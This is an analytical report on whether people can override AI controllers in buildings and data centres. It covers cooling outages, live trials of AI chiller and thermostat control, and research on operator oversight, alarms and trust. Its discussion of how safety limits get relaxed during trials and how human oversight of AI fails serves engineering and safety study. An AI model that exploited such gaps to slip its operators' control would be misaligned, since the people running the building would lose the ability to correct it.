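Manual commands can also cause failures. On 14 October 2023, a contractor working on a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore wrongly sent a signal to close the valves of the chilled-water buffer tanks, according to Data Center Dynamics. Some halls overheated. DBS and Citibank had systems there, and their services were down for more than 12 hours. A minister told Singapore's parliament that about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed, as did 810,000 attempts to reach the banks' digital services (Mothership, 2023).

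Both banks had backup data centres, but neither could switch to them properly. TechSpot attributes this to a network misconfiguration at DBS and connectivity problems at Citibank. As with the lift switch, these problems emerged when the banks needed their backups. Singapore's financial regulator told both banks to investigate why their backups had not restored service quickly.

A safety envelope that applied only to an AI controller would not have stopped the contractor's command. The BMS could also check human commands, for example by refusing to close the tank valves while the halls need the water. But a check that can refuse a person's command weakens the manual override, and it may one day refuse a command that was right. For most equipment, a better compromise is to show the likely consequence and ask for confirmation, perhaps from a second person if the work is planned.

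Staff can also cause a failure by leaving something undone. In late November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading at CME Group, a large exchange operator, for more than ten hours. CyrusOne told Bloomberg that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that the cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose.

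Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classifies the same event as a mechanical and thermal failure at a single point. Both explanations can be true. The missed procedure explains how the trouble started, but not why one mistake could interrupt a major exchange for most of a day. Beyond measures involving staff, CyrusOne said it had installed extra backup cooling, according to Dey's report for Reuters, which couldn't immediately verify this.

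These two failures give reason to doubt that a building is safe once a person is in charge. Manual override replaces the risk of AI error with the risk of operator error. This is worthwhile if the AI is relying on a faulty sensor, but much less so if the operator is tired, new to the plant or halfway through an upgrade.

### A fan that ran all weekend

Most failures in ordinary buildings are too small for an inquiry. The Fifth Estate, an Australian publication on sustainable property, reports an example from the technology consultant Josh Nicholson. A truck damaged an air-quality sensor at an industrial facility on a Friday afternoon. The sensor reported bad air instead of a fault, so the control system ran a fan at full speed all weekend.

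The control system responded correctly to the reading it had, and the error was on the safe side. A damaged sensor that always reported clean air could have left people without enough ventilation. The site lacked an alarm that reached someone before Monday. No limit on the air-quality reading could have distinguished real pollution from a broken sensor, but an alert based on how long the fan had been running might have helped. For example, the BMS could alert someone when a fan has run at 100% for four hours in an empty building.

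An operator who got that alert could check the reading against a second sensor and then override the fan. The story is one consultant's recollection, with no site name or date, so it's only an illustration. But it is probably more typical of everyday building work than a stock exchange losing its cooling.

### How far the cases can be trusted

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure path exists. The Sydney incident showed that a chiller may not accept a manual restart when a technician reaches it, and Grenfell showed that a firefighters' switch can fail in a working lift. Designers can use such cases as a checklist.

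The cases can't show how often overrides fail, because nobody counts how often people use them. Suppose the press and operators describe 20 failed overrides in a year. That would be a 1% failure rate if people used overrides 2,000 times that year, but a 50% rate if they used them 40 times.

Xcel's scheme is unusual in having a count of how often customers lost their override, which was in one event out of 36, or about 3%. The company withdrew the override in that event because of an emergency. By its account, no earlier event had called for the lock, so the override was unavailable in the only event of that kind. The 3% is therefore very weak evidence of whether an override will work in a crisis.

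Successful overrides rarely appear in published incident records. The Sydney team restarted eight of 13 chillers, and those restarts are on record only because the other five failed. If the team had restarted all 13 in time, customers would not have noticed and Microsoft would probably not have published anything about it. Published incidents therefore make manual override look less effective than it is, by an unknown amount.

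The choice of buildings also skews the records. Large data centres have night staff and dense monitoring, which most offices lack. But data centre rooms heat up much faster, so an office might respond worse and still come to less harm.

Operators write many of these accounts about themselves, and early versions can be wrong. In its preliminary report on Sydney, Microsoft said that the site needed more people, but the later review put more weight on the order of the restarts and on the software. A company also has reasons to prefer some explanations, since "human error" by a contractor is less damaging to it than a flaw in a design that it sells to every customer.

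An AI controller's part in a failure could be especially easy to miss. If it had chosen a high setpoint for the chilled water an hour before a chiller tripped, the hall would have overheated sooner, but the report might mention only the chiller. To detect the AI's contribution, investigators would need a record of every command, who or what sent it, and which command the equipment was following at the time. Where the BMS keeps no such record, an incident report that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that AI played no part.

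## What live trials of AI controllers report

In a live trial, an AI controller is definitely running the plant, and its developers are usually there to record what it does. Such trials are still rare. Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of the studies it covered on reinforcement learning in buildings had tested a controller in a real building. Researchers mostly run these trials to measure energy savings, so they collect data on overrides only incidentally, and some of the most useful data is from hours they left out of their results.

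### Google hands over the controls in 2018

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built software that recommended settings for the cooling plants in Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. The company blog post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

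Google then let the AI control the plant directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, chooses settings and sends them to the data centre. A person who approved each set would face 288 decisions a day. Under the old system, a recommendation had no effect if the operator ignored it, but under direct control the AI's settings take effect unless someone steps in. The operator therefore relies on the override for protection instead of approving each change.

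Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before a command reaches the equipment, the software drops low-confidence actions, and the cloud software and the local control system each check the rest against their own limits. During operation, the system continuously monitors for broken limits and keeps the cloud and the plant in constant communication. The other four safeguards concern leaving AI control. The plant automatically switches to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit, the changeover is smooth, the site's conventional rules remain as a backup, and operators can override any AI action at any time.

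The list covers most of what an engineer would ask for, but it describes a design and contains no test results. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state, and they don't report how often the plant entered it or how often an operator took over.

Gamble and Gao report that when direct control began, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically, and nine months later they used about 30% less. They credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These are the company's own figures, and because they compare the plants with their own past, they can't fully separate the AI's effect from changes in weather, server loads and maintenance.

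Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen that range later. A clean safety record from 2018 would therefore apply only to the narrow range, and the operators would need new evidence each time Google widened it.

### Two chiller plants on alternate days

Luo and colleagues then adapted the data centre algorithm for two commercial sites outside Google, where the demand for cooling rises and falls with the number of people inside. Their experiments, published in 2022, were much better designed than the 2018 comparison. The AI and the sequence of operations ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team compared the two controllers only across hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, so that a mild day for one wasn't compared with a hot day for the other.

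The AI used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had improved those rules before the trial began, which if anything made them harder to beat. The savings were largest in cool weather with a light load and shrank when heat and heavy demand pushed the equipment close to its capacity, leaving the AI fewer choices. Both tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, so they are weaker evidence about the hottest weeks, when a loss of cooling would do the most harm.

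The AI had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the plant's future readings. These limits were hard to write because, although facility managers can usually recognise a bad situation on sight, these managers had never needed to list every one in advance in a form that software could check.

The controller checked the limits on future readings with the test μ + ασ ≤ u, where α, the weight on the networks' disagreement σ, was 1. If σ captured all the uncertainty and the errors were normally distributed, a command that only just passed would still break its limit about one time in six.

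Raising α to 2 would reduce that to about one time in 44, but the controller would also reject more acceptable commands. For example, with a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.4°F and a spread of 0.5°F, a command passes at α = 1, because the sum is 44.9°F, but fails at α = 2, because the sum is 45.4°F. No value of α helps with an error that all ten networks share. If they were all trained on data from the same faulty sensor, their predictions may be close together and still be wrong.

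In some cycles every command failed a check, which is one of the conditions for automatic fallback. Luo and colleagues investigated and found that some limits conflicted with each other. They also compared the AI's choices with those made under the old rules and found that other limits were too strict, because the old rules had sometimes led to actions that the AI wasn't allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax these limits.

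Relaxing the limits was reasonable, since a limit that ordinary operation breaks is probably wrong. The old rules also broke some of the limits, about as often as the AI did, so a count of violations partly measures how well people wrote the limits. But relaxing a limit during a live trial also widens what the AI may do. Someone outside the AI team needs to approve the change, or the limits will gradually expand to allow whatever the AI tends to do.

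If the controllers alternated daily for three months, each site had about 90 handovers, about 45 of them from the AI to the old rules. The energy savings suggest that these handovers usually worked, because the AI's days and the other days would have used about the same energy if the switch had done nothing.

Luo and colleagues removed the two hours after each handover from their analysis, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. That was the right choice for measuring energy, but those hours matter most for studying overrides, because they would show whether the water temperature jumped, whether a chiller tripped and how long the plant took to settle. With a handover every day, the excluded hours add up to about 8% of the running time.

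Luo and colleagues used several measures to deal with the difficulties of a real plant, including a separate rule for the number of chillers and repeated changes to the limits. They considered it impossible to assess how much each measure contributed, because the trials were short and conditions varied. During the experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned the AI's commands into equipment commands. The 9% and 13% energy savings and the safety record therefore describe a system that its developers kept adjusting.

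The 2022 results are encouraging for the chiller plant controller that Trane now sells, but the trials didn't test that product or how its customers' staff would override it.

### Two winters in an Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues tested AI control in an occupied detached house from the 1920s in West Lafayette, Indiana. As far as they knew, the published field experiments with reinforcement learning in homes before their trial totaled 43 days.

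The study compared two controllers. The first, which ran in February and March 2023, used model predictive control: it planned the next 24 hours with a model of the house, carried out the first step and then planned again. The second, which ran for a month from 23 January 2025, used reinforcement learning. It also planned with a model, but it kept adjusting that model and its own priorities. Both sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour, and the heat pump's own controls operated the heat pump to meet it. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to six in the morning and 20°C for the rest of the day.

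| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

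The 95% confidence intervals, shown in brackets, are too wide to establish which AI controller saved more. Adjusting for indoor temperature removes the savings that came from keeping the house cooler, and this lowers the estimate for reinforcement learning from 20.9% to 8.0%. Because a high savings figure can come partly from a colder house, it can be a reason to ask whether anyone wanted to override the AI.

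The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the month of reinforcement learning. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when the setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18°C, the occupants' stated preference for that time. A temperature alarm would not have gone off in those two cases, because the only sign of a problem was that a person felt cold. This is a good argument for letting occupants keep control of the thermostat.

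Both controllers had a fixed floor of 17°C. A separate layer blocked any lower setpoint that the learning software chose. Mulayim and colleagues credit this simple safety envelope with ensuring that the house never became unsafe. That is a little generous, because the floor applies only to the setpoint. If the heat pump had broken down, a setpoint of 17°C would not have kept the house warm.

Failures of outside data services or measuring equipment interrupted the reinforcement learning five times, for about seven days in total, or nearly a quarter of the trial. Each fault took a student between half a day and two days to resolve. Because the AI only sent setpoints, the heat pump could keep following the thermostat in the meantime, though possibly with a setpoint meant for another time of day. The analysis excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. As with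 the chiller plants, these exclusions make the energy comparison cleaner but remove the periods that would show how the house performed without the AI.

The controller also saved energy, although during the month its model wrongly came to represent sunshine as cooling the house. Mulayim and colleagues think the physical structure built into the model prevented erratic behaviour. They may be right, but the trial ran in January, and a sunny spell in April could have exposed the mistake.

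One of their lessons is to read the setpoint back from the thermostat after each command, since a command that never arrives would otherwise corrupt the AI's training data. A mismatch could also mean that an occupant had turned the dial. If communication faults were recorded so that they could be ruled out, this check would be a simple way to count manual overrides, which their results don't include.

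### Language models have hardly left the simulator

Agents built on language models are the newest candidates for controlling buildings, and they have the least evidence behind them. Neubauer and colleagues rated none of their 66 studies as ready for use now. To count as ready, a system needed sustained or repeated use in real operation, under human oversight and without authority over safety-critical actions. No study reported such use, so the result reflects a lack of trials rather than evidence that language models failed in them.

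The three papers rated as near-term come from only two projects. One paper describes a tool that extracts information from building documents and does not control anything. The other two describe the same experiment, in which a language model set the air conditioning in a real office over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. They report energy savings of 47.9% when the language model worked alone. That is far more than the chiller trials achieved, and I would want to see it repeated in a second office before relying on it.

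The rest of the evidence on control comes mostly from simulation, which accounts for 12 of the 15 control studies. Neubauer and colleagues found one study of a hospital's chillers that was labelled a field study, although its methods section described tests in a simulation calibrated to the plant. In a simulation, an operator's screen freezes only if someone programs it to, so such a study can't reveal much about overrides.

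For any near-term use, Neubauer and colleagues set out a minimum package of six requirements:

- answers that draw on trusted documents, metadata or logs from the building
- human review before any output that bears on safety takes effect
- fixed safety limits outside the language model
- a fallback controller or an operator override that works when the model is unavailable
- logs of prompts, sources, outputs and overrides
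- tests on real building data before deployment

The fourth requirement is the important one for a building at night, but it is too weak because it can be met with either a fallback controller or an operator override. A building needs both, because automatic fallback usually misses a reading that is wrong but believable, and an override alone would leave an outage at three in the morning unhandled until somebody woke up. The override also has to work while the model is running normally but giving bad instructions, which is harder to notice than an outage.

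One person did all the review's coding, with no second reader to check the judgements. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it may leave out failed deployments. Companies have little reason to publish these, though they would be the most useful cases for anyone designing an override.

### What nobody counted

None of the three accounts of live control gives the figures needed to judge an override.

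| Trial | Manual overrides | Automatic fallbacks | Time to regain control | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao, data centres | No count | No count | No figure | No count |
| Luo and colleagues, chiller plants | No count | No count | No figure | No count |
| Mulayim and colleagues, house | No count | No count, but five interruptions | No figure, but about seven days' downtime in total | No count |

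Neubauer and colleagues did not collect these figures from the studies they reviewed. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe has run only in shadow mode, so it can't yet produce them.

Good energy and comfort results do not show that the manual override works. Suppose two identical chiller plants have the same AI controller, but in one of them an electrician has connected the "AI off" switch to the wrong terminal. If nobody presses the switch during a three-month trial, both plants will have the same savings and water temperatures, so the results will not reveal the fault. Such a fault is more likely to go unnoticed with a better controller, because operators need to stop it less often.

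Averages can also hide a short, serious failure. In a three-month trial where the AI runs the plant on alternate days, it is in control for about 990 hours, excluding two hours per handover. If the water were too warm for four of those hours and nobody could switch the AI off, the report could still truthfully state that the plant stayed within its limits for 99.6% of that time.

The handovers at Luo and colleagues' sites are better evidence than this. Suppose that all 45 or so changes from the AI to the old rules at one site worked, although Luo and colleagues do not say whether they did. If the attempts are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of 45 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 6.4%, so a perfect record would still be compatible with a switch that fails about once in 16 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the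 failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes and no failures.

Even 300 successes would mostly be planned handovers, which, like the ordinary events in Xcel's thermostat scheme, are weak evidence of how an override works in an emergency. The developers also watched these trials closely and knew the system better than a night technician would.

Counts of manual overrides would help, but they would need explanations. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) draws on seven years of operation at more than 30 indoor farming facilities, where plants depend on tight control of temperature and humidity. Facilities that tried to go straight to autonomous control met more resistance from staff and had more frequent manual overrides. The AI may have performed worse there, or staff may have trusted it less and overridden it when it was right. The facilities also weren't assigned at random, so those that tried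 this may have differed in other ways.

Overrides are also hard to interpret in homes. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) points out that someone might turn a thermostat because the software predicted badly, they were cold, they did not understand the automation, they disagreed with someone else in the household, or they were worried about the bill. Several of these reasons can apply at once. A fall in overrides is equally hard to interpret, because people also stop using a control once they learn that it does nothing.

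A trial report would therefore need to give the reason for each override, when the person acted, when the equipment responded and who let the AI resume. For each fault, it would need to give when the fault began and when someone learned of it. Little of this would require new equipment. Any trial that switches between an AI and the old rules already produces dozens of handovers, and researchers could publish the data from the first two hours after each one separately instead of discarding it.

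## What studies of people show

A manual override helps only if a person notices that the automatic system is failing, takes over correctly and later gives control back. Developers of AI controllers have hardly measured these steps in buildings. Psychologists have studied them for decades, mostly in laboratories and in simulators of cockpits and power plants. Connected thermostats also record how often people override automatic settings at home.

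*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which successful human oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. A weakness in any of the three limits oversight as a whole. If each goes well four times in five, all three go well only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

### The hardest tasks with the least practice

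In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, she argued, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails, but watching gives little practice at taking over.

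Skilled operators change a process with a few well-judged adjustments, while novices make it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so someone who has only monitored a plant for a long time may have become a novice again. When that person has to take manual control, something has usually gone wrong with the plant, and dealing with it takes more skill than normal operation.

An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A technician woken by an alarm at two in the morning has had no such preparation, and has no time for it if a server room will overheat in about 13 minutes.

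Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

The hardest problem she describes is checking the computer's decisions. Owners install automatic control because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, then ask a person to check them. Luo and colleagues' controller compared about 100,000 combinations every five minutes. An operator can judge whether the water temperature it chose looks acceptable, but not whether the calculation was right.

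Good control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a chiller slowly loses capacity, the AI can keep the rooms comfortable by running the other chillers harder, until a hot day uses up the spare capacity. The operator then discovers the fault late, when the rooms suddenly get too warm.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies, and not all of its argument applies to buildings. She worried that operators would lose manual skills they had once used daily. Most building operators never moved the valves by hand, because fixed rules ran the plant before the AI did. They may instead lose the habit of choosing setpoints and deciding when to start another chiller. This is a smaller loss, but a manual override requires operators to make exactly those decisions.

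### Does better automation make recovery worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more of a job automation does, the better things should go while it works and the worse they should go when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, members of the same group combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, and the results broadly fitted the prediction.

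The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse performance. For routine work, the average across 16 experiments was +0.51. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, the average across nine experiments was −0.34. People also tended to know less about the state of the system as automation increased (−0.29). Ranks show how consistently performance fell but not how far, so a building owner can't use the −0.34 to estimate how many takeovers would fail.

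The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six seem to have measured that performance. A screen that shows which chiller is losing efficiency only analyses information, whereas an AI controller chooses actions. Google's earlier system also chose actions, because it recommended settings for operators to carry out. Asking operators to approve each command may therefore preserve less of their skill than it appears to.

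Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. A student who learned a simulated task that morning doesn't have years of experience to lose or to rely on.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews, who are much closer to a plant operator. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. Their awareness of the situation rose with automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. The predicted drop in performance after a failure did not appear.

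Wickens and colleagues replied that the study should have tested a failure of the automation, a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working, and working automation may well make a plant fault easier to handle. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings mattered, when it should have tested whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real effect.

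Buildings have both kinds of failure. The nuclear study is more relevant when a chiller trips while the AI is working properly, and in that case the AI may help the operator cope. If the AI is following a bad sensor, the laboratory experiments are more relevant because the automation itself has failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how strong the effect is in real workplaces.

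In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. If they are right, the best evidence about a building's operators would have to come from watching them work in real buildings.

### False alarms do more damage than misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge left its permitted range.

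One group had no alarm for the gauge, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. All of one alarm's errors were false alarms, and all of the other's were missed failures. After some practice, each student completed 80 half-minute trials, half of which contained a real failure.

| Alarm | Detection score (d′) | Average response time | Correct answers |
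|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 95% |
| 32 missed failures | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 89% |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 82% |

The detection score measures how well people distinguish real failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they press the key. The last column is calculated from how often the students agreed with the alarm.

Students whose alarm often went off falsely were worse at telling when there was a failure than students with no alarm, and they took more than twice as long to respond. They agreed with 93% of real alarms but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose alarm was always right. Dixon and colleagues think the students with false alarms were checking the gauge before believing the alarm.

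The false alarms also disrupted the joystick task. These students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, because their alarm never missed a failure. But even then they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop trusting the whole system, even when the alarm is silent.

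The figures themselves don't transfer to a building. In the false-alarm group, 40 of the 72 alarms were real, whereas in the earlier example of a test that is wrong one time in fifty, only two of 175 were. The experimenters also told the students which kind of error to expect. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right, but a technician who dismisses an alarm from home may never find out whether that was the right decision.

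The experiment still gives a good reason to reduce false alarms before adding new alarms about the AI. How far to go depends on how much harm each error does. A missed call could lead to the loss of a laboratory's frozen samples, which is worse than waking a technician needlessly.

### Watching an AI agent at work

Most recent research on people supervising AI agents concerns software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed.

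A building operator could easily make the same mistake. If the sensor in the common supply pipe reads 2°F low, a careful operator might check that the temperature chart shows 45°F and that no alarm is active. Both checks rely on the faulty sensor. A reading from a second thermometer would reveal the error, but the screen doesn't prompt the operator to take one.

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between people's sense that they are overseeing the agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether that oversight works. A BMS can log which screens an operator opened and which alarms they acknowledged, but this doesn't prove that the operator would have caught a fault. Visible failures prompted some participants to look more closely, though the effect didn't always last. This supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

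*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most work on overseeing AI either uses narrow and rather artificial checking tasks or is largely theoretical. The evidence here has the same weakness. Coding also differs from running a chiller plant because a programmer can repeat the same test, while a building keeps getting warmer as the operator investigates.

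*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance. People can contribute preferences and knowledge that the agent lacks, as an occupant does by turning a thermostat. Contributing these is a different skill from spotting the agent's mistakes, and someone may be good at only one of them.

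The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of a possible feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Alarm filters that learn from operators' feedback, such as Honeywell's True Alarm, could have this problem. If tired technicians dismiss real alarms along with false ones, the filter may learn to hide both. Anyone training such a filter would need to check dismissed alarms against what later happened in the plant.

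### Why surveys of trust can mislead

Few building operators have supervised an AI controller for long, so the evidence on trust comes mainly from other workplaces. It suggests that people can judge themselves too favorably or too harshly. The people checking code felt about equally confident whether or not they were finding the defects. By contrast, the nuclear crews rated themselves as more out of touch with the plant when it was more automated, but their measured performance didn't fall. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance, while Wickens and colleagues thought the crews' ratings deserved more.

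Operators can also show distrust through their actions. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their skill, and to how unpleasant it is to have a boring job with a lot of responsibility. This is an anecdote about an unnamed plant, but if it is typical, frequent overrides may reflect how operators feel about their work as much as how well the controller performs.

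A useful survey would therefore include questions about specific situations. For example, researchers could ask operators which reading they would believe if a handheld thermometer disagreed with the AI's sensor, then compare each answer with what that operator does when this happens.

### How often occupants override

Demand response is a convenient way to study overrides at home, because the utility changes the temperature and the occupants can usually change it back. Sarran and colleagues' *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 connected thermostats in North America during the summer of 2019. The average event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The override rate was 12.9%, and the utilities lost a roughly similar share of the demand reduction they had expected. A utility expecting a 10 MW reduction might therefore have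 got closer to 9 MW.

Other data give higher rates. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* uses data donated by customers of the thermostat maker Ecobee. Occupants overrode 35% of the utility's control, which raised energy use at peak times. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response* uses data from 701 Quebec households to simulate ten buildings under a reinforcement learning controller. It puts winter overrides at about 21% and warns that a model without overrides could overestimate how much the controller can reduce demand.

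A designer can't apply any of these rates to an office. They come from different seasons and climates, and the overrides may have been counted differently. If 20 out of 100 homes override a three-hour event with half an hour left, the override rate is 20% by homes but about 3% by hours. The households had also joined a scheme or shared their data, so they may be unusually comfortable with automatic control, or unusually quick to adjust it.

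*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* describes a model of how long people wait before overriding a change, based on data recorded every five minutes by 27,764 thermostats. On average, a 2°F override came after about 30 minutes and an 8°F override after about 15. People act faster when they are more uncomfortable, but an AI controller that makes a decision every five minutes could still make three to six decisions before the first override.

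According to Sarran and colleagues, override rates depended particularly on how often people normally changed their setpoint, the outdoor temperature, the length of the demand response event and the occupants' previous experience of demand response. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 US households, also identifies housing type and previous overrides as predictors. Two households with the same controller and indoor temperature may therefore have quite different override rates.

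### Overrides that staff leave in place

Comparable figures on how often staff in commercial buildings forget to release overrides are hard to find. A building management system (BMS) could count these overrides by checking which priority slots stay full and for how long.

The wasted energy is easier to estimate. Suppose an operator manually sets a fan to 100% speed at 18:00 on Friday and nobody releases the override until 08:00 on Monday, although 60% would have been enough. In an ideal duct system, a fan's power varies with the cube of its speed, so at 60% speed it needs 0.6³, or about 22%, of its full power. A fan that uses 10 kW at full speed would therefore waste about 7.8 kW for 62 hours, or roughly 490 kWh. A real fan would usually waste somewhat less, because many systems hold a minimum duct pressure whatever the airflow.

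The operator may have been right to override the AI on Friday, perhaps because a meeting room was stuffy and the AI was slow to respond. The override became wrong once everyone went home. An expiry time or a reminder deals with this kind of mistake, but not with an override that was wrong from the start.

### Too few overrides and too many

Laboratory studies and thermostat data seem to conflict. People in the laboratory miss failures and intervene too little, while people at home intervene often, even when the controller is doing exactly what the utility asked. In both settings, people respond to problems they can easily notice, and much of the difference probably comes from what they can perceive. Occupants feel the heat themselves and don't need to diagnose anything, while an operator often has only readings, which may be wrong.

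Both also show that an override can correct a bad controller or degrade a good one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore lists the risks of human intervention among those that oversight must reduce. An override during a demand-response event relieves an overheated occupant but adds load when the grid is shortest of power. Dixon and colleagues' students faced the same trade-off. Those whose alarm missed failures caught 95% of the missed failures, but they also reported a failure 18% of the time when the alarm was correctly silent.

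This worked reasonably well in the experiment because half the trials contained a failure. A usable AI controller would be wrong much less often. If ten of its 1,000 decisions were wrong, operators overriding at the students' rates would correct 9.5 of those ten on average. They would also override about 178 of the 990 good decisions, so about 95% of their overrides would replace a good decision.

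Real operators would probably become more reluctant to step in if they rarely found anything wrong, so these numbers are only an illustration. Even at these rates, the overrides could be worthwhile. They do more good than harm if

9.5 × benefit of a correct override > 178 × cost of a needless one

which means that a correct override has to be worth about 19 times what a needless one costs. Preventing water from freezing in an evaporator easily meets that test if a needless override only wastes an hour of energy savings. Adjusting an office setpoint by one degree probably doesn't.

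### The objection that oversight gives false reassurance

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the evidence is against the assumption behind these policies, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility for the damage.

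The argument might apply to a building as follows. An owner has doubts about an AI controller with loose safety limits. The vendor replies that operators can override it at any time, so the owner accepts the controller. One night the rooms overheat, and the technician is blamed in the incident report for not using the override. If the vendor hadn't offered the override as reassurance, the owner might have insisted on tighter limits.

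An override can therefore leave a building worse off even if it often works. For example, a tightly limited controller might cause ten harmful faults a year with nobody watching. Because the owner relies on operators to step in, he or she might accept a looser controller that causes 20. The operators would then have to stop ten faults a year to match the tighter controller. If they stopped only eight, the building would have 12 harmful faults a year instead of ten.

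The experiments support Green's doubts about people's abilities, especially when a fault gives no warning. His argument is somewhat weaker for buildings because people eventually notice an overheated room, whereas an official who approves a wrong decision about a stranger may never learn of it. In a server room, though, people may notice the heat too late.

Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. For a building, this would mean showing that the people on duty at night can catch the particular faults the owner expects them to catch.

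### Can better oversight answer the objection?

The people in *Looks Fine to Me* did plenty of checking but didn't collect the evidence that mattered. Operators told only to "supervise the AI" could easily make the same mistake. One answer is to give them narrower tasks, such as "compare the supply pipe sensor with the gauge on the pipe at the start of each shift". That task specifies the evidence, takes a minute and needs no understanding of neural networks. But a checklist covers only the faults its author thought of, so it wouldn't include closing the outdoor-air dampers on a smoky evening if the author hadn't considered smoke.

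To keep operators from losing skill, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that isn't possible. Even a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant. In a building, the operator would need to practise choosing the setpoints and deciding which chillers to run. Switching off the AI for an hour isn't enough, because the operator may just watch while the sequence of operations runs the equipment.

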